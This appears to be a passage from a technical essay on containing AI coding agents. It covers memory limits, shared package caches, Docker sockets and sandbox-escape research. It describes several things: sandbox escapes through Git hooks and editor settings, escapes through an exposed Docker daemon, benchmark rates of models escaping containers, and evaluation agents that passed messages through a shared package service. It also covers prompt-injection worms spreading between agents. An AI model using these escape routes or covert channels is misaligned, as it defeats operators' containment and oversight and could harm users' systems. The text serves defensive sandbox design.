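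Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) later tested AgentCgroup against their competing system, *TenonAgent*, by running batches of agents on a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup prevented out-of-memory kills but took 293.4 minutes to finish a batch of data analysis tasks, compared with 43.4 minutes without any control and 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent. They had set `memory.high` to 400 MB for every task they classed as light. When such a task needed more, the kernel kept evicting memory and loading it again, and the task almost stopped.

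Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and classified whole tasks in advance, whereas AgentCgroup's published design sets a limit for each call. Their result is therefore better evidence about a low `memory.high` than about AgentCgroup as a whole. Heo recommends `memory.high` when another process watches the group and can raise the limit or end the work. In TenonAgent, which is closer to this arrangement, an ordinary program checks memory every 100 ms, keeps 256 MiB in reserve, and tells the kernel which sandboxes may run. It also shuts down idle sandboxes and rebuilds them when the agent needs them again.

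### When the agent declares its own needs

AgentCgroup's third part lets the agent hint at how much memory a command will need. Before a test run, the agent can set `AGENT_RESOURCE_HINT="memory:high"`, and the wrapper chooses a matching `memory.high` value. If the command still runs out of memory, the wrapper reports the command's peak memory use and suggests a smaller job. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents give useful hints.

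Like a Kubernetes claim, the hint is a request that something else has to grant. The agent may misjudge its needs, since it often can't know what a test suite will load. It also has a reason to overstate them, because a high declaration has no downside for it and a low one may slow its command. An attacker could also inject instructions to declare `memory:high` every time.

A declaration should therefore choose a limit within the agent's budget and never enlarge that budget. Suppose `agents/a` has a budget of 4 GB, `memory:low` gives a command 256 MB and `memory:high` gives it 3 GB. If the agent always declares `high`, its commands compete with each other, but their total stays within 4 GB. The second agent is safe as long as the two budgets together fit in the machine's memory. If the operator has promised more memory than the machine has, one agent can still slow the other by exaggerating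 its needs. Because agents can exaggerate, the operator should also set the priority between them.

*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on declarations. Its server requires an agent to declare the memory, processor time and disk traffic each command needs, and it holds the command until enough is free. It corrects each declaration by comparing earlier declarations with what those commands used. If past commands used a quarter of the declared memory on average, a declaration of 2,000 MB reserves 500 MB.

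On a machine with 4 GB of memory, the results for 75 tasks were:

| | Tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduling | 64 | 3,392 s |
| Each task's peak reserved throughout | 75 | 6,837 s |
| ToolSched | 75 | 3,254 s |

These agents had no reason to make false declarations. When memory runs out, ToolSched stops the command that most exceeds its declaration relative to how long it has run. This discourages agents from declaring too little, but ToolSched would stop a command with an exaggerated declaration among the last. Only the correction based on past use counters exaggeration, and it can also reserve too little for a command that really does need a lot of memory.

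TenonAgent predicts each action's memory use instead of asking the agent to estimate it. Its predictor identified 82.9 percent of the actions that used more than 1,024 MiB. The kernel still has to enforce a limit when either method's estimate is wrong.

### What a quota does not restrict

Cgroups can also share a resource without a fixed limit. With `cpu.weight`, busy groups split processor time in proportion to their weights, including any time that idle groups leave unused. This usually suits agents better than a strict `cpu.max`, because agents spend so much time waiting for the model.

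Weights and limits both protect other agents from one that uses too much, but neither restricts what a process does with its share. Git operations needed only 13.5 MB on average in Zheng and colleagues' measurements, so even an agent in the smallest group could push the whole source tree to a stranger's server. Preventing that requires file and network restrictions, but these don't stop a fork bomb, so a sandbox needs both kinds of control.

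Ordinary commands on DeepSeek's platform caused failures that limits on memory and processor time would not have prevented. One agent ran `grep` on every file from the root directory down, and the command read a special file under `/proc`, triggering a bug that crashed the kernel. Another ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output. The cgroup setting `io.max` limits how fast a group reads and writes, but not how much data it stores, so a harness that records output has to limit the output's length.

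## Shared services and files that connect separate containers

Even if both Python agents have their own namespaces, file rules, user accounts and memory limits, and all of these work, the first agent can still affect the second through the package cache, because the first is allowed to write to it and the second installs from it. Containers can also affect each other through a shared Linux namespace or a shared GPU. The easiest connections to overlook are the services, files and sockets that each party has a good reason to use.

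### A shared cache carries code and messages

The obvious danger is an altered package. If the second project's lock file records a checksum for each package, `pip` can reject any file that doesn't match. The lock file has to come from somewhere the first agent cannot write to.

Checksums do not stop agents from passing messages through a shared service. In July 2026, agents in separate evaluation containers communicated through a shared package service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR adds that the agents needed only the permissions required to install packages, and that the service is not explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate.

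A read-only account may not fix this problem, because reading from a cache can change it. When a client asks a caching service for a package it doesn't have, the service fetches the package and stores it, and other clients may be able to see the change. For this purpose, a cache is read-only only if no request from one agent changes what another can observe.

| Remedy | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
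| Checksums from a trusted list | Altered packages, but not messages | Someone has to update the list with every new version |
| A read-only cache that a trusted process fills | Altered packages and messages left in the cache | The agent waits when it needs a package that isn't there yet |
| A separate cache for each container | The same | Repeated downloads and more disk space |

Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends separating the authority to read from the authority to write. For the package cache, agents would get read access, and only a trusted process could add packages. An agent that needs a package that isn't in the cache would send that process the name and version. The process should then download the package from the registry itself, since accepting the agent's copy would again let an agent put its own files in the shared cache.

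Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM with separate caches. Docker's *Architecture* explains that sandboxes don't share container images or image layers, and that each one's disk use grows as the agent builds images and installs packages. The exception is a shared store of agent skills, which sandboxes for supported agents mount read-only by default. If an administrator changes that setting, existing sandboxes keep their old mounts until someone recreates them.

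Separate caches lose much of their value if every container fills its cache through the same proxy. The proxy also tends to have internet access that its clients lack, so a client that can make it contact an arbitrary address can use it as a confused deputy. OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its high-risk workloads can still reach, so that none of them provides a less protected way out.

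### Project files that a program outside will run

An agent must be able to edit the project, and some of its files are instructions to other programs. Docker lists Git hooks, build files, editor tasks, the settings of AI tools, and configuration for continuous integration (servers that build and test code after each push). A developer who commits, builds or just opens the project in an editor may run whatever the agent wrote in these files, outside the sandbox and with the developer's full authority.

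In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven ways around the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They did the research for the security company Pillar. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load.

| Class of cause | Findings | Products |
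|---|---|---|
| A program outside the sandbox treats project files as trusted settings or code | 4 | Cursor (three), Antigravity (one) |
| The sandbox allows everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list has gaps | 1 | Antigravity |
| The harness considers a command safe because of its name | 1 | Codex |
| The agent can reach a privileged service outside the sandbox | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |

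The vendors disagreed about how serious the findings were. Miner (2026) reports in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* that Cursor was fixed in versions 3.0.0 and 3.1.2 and Codex in version 0.95.0. Google rated both Antigravity findings as difficult to exploit, and Pillar lists no fix for either. In response to the finding about the privileged service, Cursor changed its product, OpenAI called the report informational, and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation.

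Google reasoned that an attacker would need to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing injected instructions. That makes an attack less likely, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories. Pillar, which sells software for watching these handoffs, showed that the routes worked but did not measure how often anyone uses them.

Protecting files one at a time probably won't be enough, because every sandbox's list of protected files gets a little more out of date whenever a tool adopts another tool's format. In one of the Cursor findings, for example, the editor ran a hook from a `.claude` settings file, a format that belongs to another company's product.

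sandbox-runtime takes the list approach and mounts Git hooks read-only. The price is that the agent can't do legitimate work on a protected file, which is tolerable for hooks but less so for a `Makefile`.

In Docker's clone mode, the sandbox mounts the developer's repository read-only, and the agent works in a private clone. When the developer fetches the agent's commits, Git doesn't transfer hooks, but it does transfer any build files and editor tasks the agent committed, so the developer still has to review those before using them. The developer also no longer sees the agent's edits live.

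Reviewing the agent's changes takes care in either arrangement. Docker warns that `git diff` doesn't show hooks, because they are inside the `.git` directory, so someone who edits alongside the agent and reads every line of the diff can still miss one. Software can help by showing developers risky commands before they run. Docker Sandboxes does this for any commands that an environment file would run on the host, and waits for approval. But this adds to the prompts that developers already tend to approve without much thought.

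Cohen and colleagues also suggest running the outside helpers under the same policy as the agent where possible. This addresses the cause of the problem, because an agent gains nothing by misleading a helper that has no more authority than it does. It is also the most disruptive remedy, since an editor's Git integration, for example, would lose the credentials it needs to push code.

### A socket that starts containers

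Some test suites start containers of their own. If the Python project needs a database, a library such as Testcontainers can have Docker start one for each test run. The library sends a request through a Unix socket to the Docker daemon, which creates the container. The daemon is a background service that normally runs as root on the host. An operator who wants these tests to work inside the agent's container may mount the socket there.

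Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, because anyone who controls it can start a container that includes any directory on the host, even the root of the file system, with no limit on what the container may change there.

The new container's processes also descend from the daemon, not from the agent's shell. Child processes inherit `no_new_privs`, Landlock rules, seccomp filters and cgroup limits from their parents, so the shell's restrictions don't apply to the new processes. The daemon sets their permissions according to the agent's request, so an agent with access to the socket can start processes outside the sandbox with permissions it chooses. In Docker's rootless mode, the daemon runs without root but still has the authority of a whole user account.

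Mounting the socket read-only stops a process from deleting or replacing the socket file, but the process can still connect to it and send any request.

An open connection to the daemon does well on several of the five tests for a grant. Someone provided it explicitly, a process can't forge one, and one process can pass it to another. It fails on attenuation, because the holder can't narrow it to starting only test databases. A handle to a Zircon job is much narrower, because it covers only that job.

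| Remedy | What the agent can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No socket | Nothing that needs Docker | Tests that start containers fail |
| A filter in front of the socket | Send the types of request that the filter allows | Upkeep, and requests the filter misreads |
| A broker with narrow requests | Start a few containers that an operator has defined | Someone writes each definition and adapts tools that expect Docker's full interface |
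| A private daemon in a microVM | Use all of Docker inside the virtual machine | A virtual machine, a daemon and an image cache for every agent |

Docker Desktop has a filter of this kind, called Enhanced Container Isolation. It stops containers from mounting the socket unless an administrator has approved their image. Docker compares the image's checksum with the approved one, so a hostile image can't gain access by using a trusted name. The administrator can then allow or deny particular Docker commands. Approval can also extend to images that developers build locally from a trusted one, but this delays a container's start by up to a second.

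Docker notes that the same command list applies to every container that may use the socket. A test runner that needs to start containers and a monitor that only needs to list them would therefore get the same rights. Docker also notes that the list doesn't yet cover some commands, including those of Compose, a tool for starting several containers together.

A filter also has to recognise every form a request can take. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-6406* reports that this filter examined only one of the two fields in which a request can specify mounts, so a container could get the socket without approval. Command rules in a harness fail for much the same reason.

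A broker avoids the problem by writing the request itself. The agent would send only `test-database`. The broker would start a container from a fixed image with no host directories mounted, put it in a cgroup under the agent's budget, connect it to the agent's network and return an address. Docker warns anyone who creates containers on behalf of others to check parameters especially carefully, and this broker would have only one to check. However, if the project needs a second database or a newer version, the agent has to wait for a person to add it.

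A private daemon suits an agent when nobody can list in advance what it will need from containers. Docker says this approach uses more resources in return for "complete isolation", but its own design allows an exception or two. For example, a gateway can start local tool servers for the agent on the host, outside the virtual machine. The gateway is itself a broker, so isolation depends on its rules as well as on the virtual machine.

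### How well models escape from weak containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models exploit mistakes like an exposed Docker daemon. The researchers put a known weakness in each of the benchmark's 18 tasks. Four tasks concern Kubernetes, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the kernel. The model gets a shell in a container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that succeeds still hasn't reached the researchers' own computers.

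In the first round, each model had five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent (a later part of the paper gives 56), and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16 percent. The large models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. The two leading models succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

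The researchers soon had to update the paper because Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of roughly 90 attempts, a success rate of about 84 percent. The earlier percentages also count every attempt, but they aren't directly comparable because the newer models had 40 times as many tokens. In all 14 failures, the model's own exploit had crashed the sandbox. Where several agents share a machine, a crash like that could stop the others' work too.

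Marchand and colleagues' results suggest that an operator can't count on an agent overlooking a mistake. The models found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended, two of them through default login details on the surrounding virtual machine. But the researchers had told the models to escape, and nobody was monitoring them, so the results don't show how likely an agent is to escape from a well-kept container during ordinary work.

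Virtual machines can also fail to contain an agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine did not contain GPT 5.6-Cyber. Even an ordinary feature like a display gave the model more to attack. This is a reason to prefer small virtual machines with few devices, such as Firecracker's, for an agent's private daemon.

### Green's argument about sandboxing

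Stronger walls would not answer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, because the danger in that essay doesn't require an agent to break through any. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. The core of the argument, which Willison (2026) quotes, concerns a worm, meaning something that copies itself from one system to the next:

1. A piece of text can hijack an agent that reads it.
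2. A hijacked agent can put the same text where other agents will read it.
3. Agents in separate sandboxes have already left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did.
4. Email, Slack and shared documents connect people's personal agents in the same way.

So the conditions for a worm exist even if every sandbox works. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on injected instructions that replicate themselves, but notes that nobody has yet seen this in real-world use.

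The third step supports the fourth less firmly than it may seem, because the evaluation agents had similar tests to pass and so had a reason to listen to each other. Assistants working for unrelated users lack that reason. But injected instructions don't depend on it, and a worm can spread even if only some of its recipients obey.

The best reply is that a shared channel is one more resource, and operators can grant narrow access to it. This relies on a distinction that the Coalition for Secure AI drew before Green wrote, between a sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and bounded authority, which determines what the agent may do with it. A worm needs agents that read text from strangers and send text to others unsupervised. If an assistant may read all its owner's mail but only draft replies, a worm could infect it but couldn't spread from it unless the owner sent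 the draft.

The limits also don't have to be perfect, because a worm dies out if each hijacked agent hijacks fewer than one other on average. If each hijacked agent writes to 20 others and one in ten obeys, it hijacks two more on average, and the worm spreads. If it can write to only five before its owner has to approve more, the average falls to 0.5.

This reply is weakest for the assistants people most want, which answer strangers' email unattended. Such an agent must both read and send email, and capping its recipients slows a worm but doesn't protect the first person it reaches. Operators could add monitoring, but Alderson objects that detecting an attack does not contain it. Alderson also quotes Anthropic's admission that reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.
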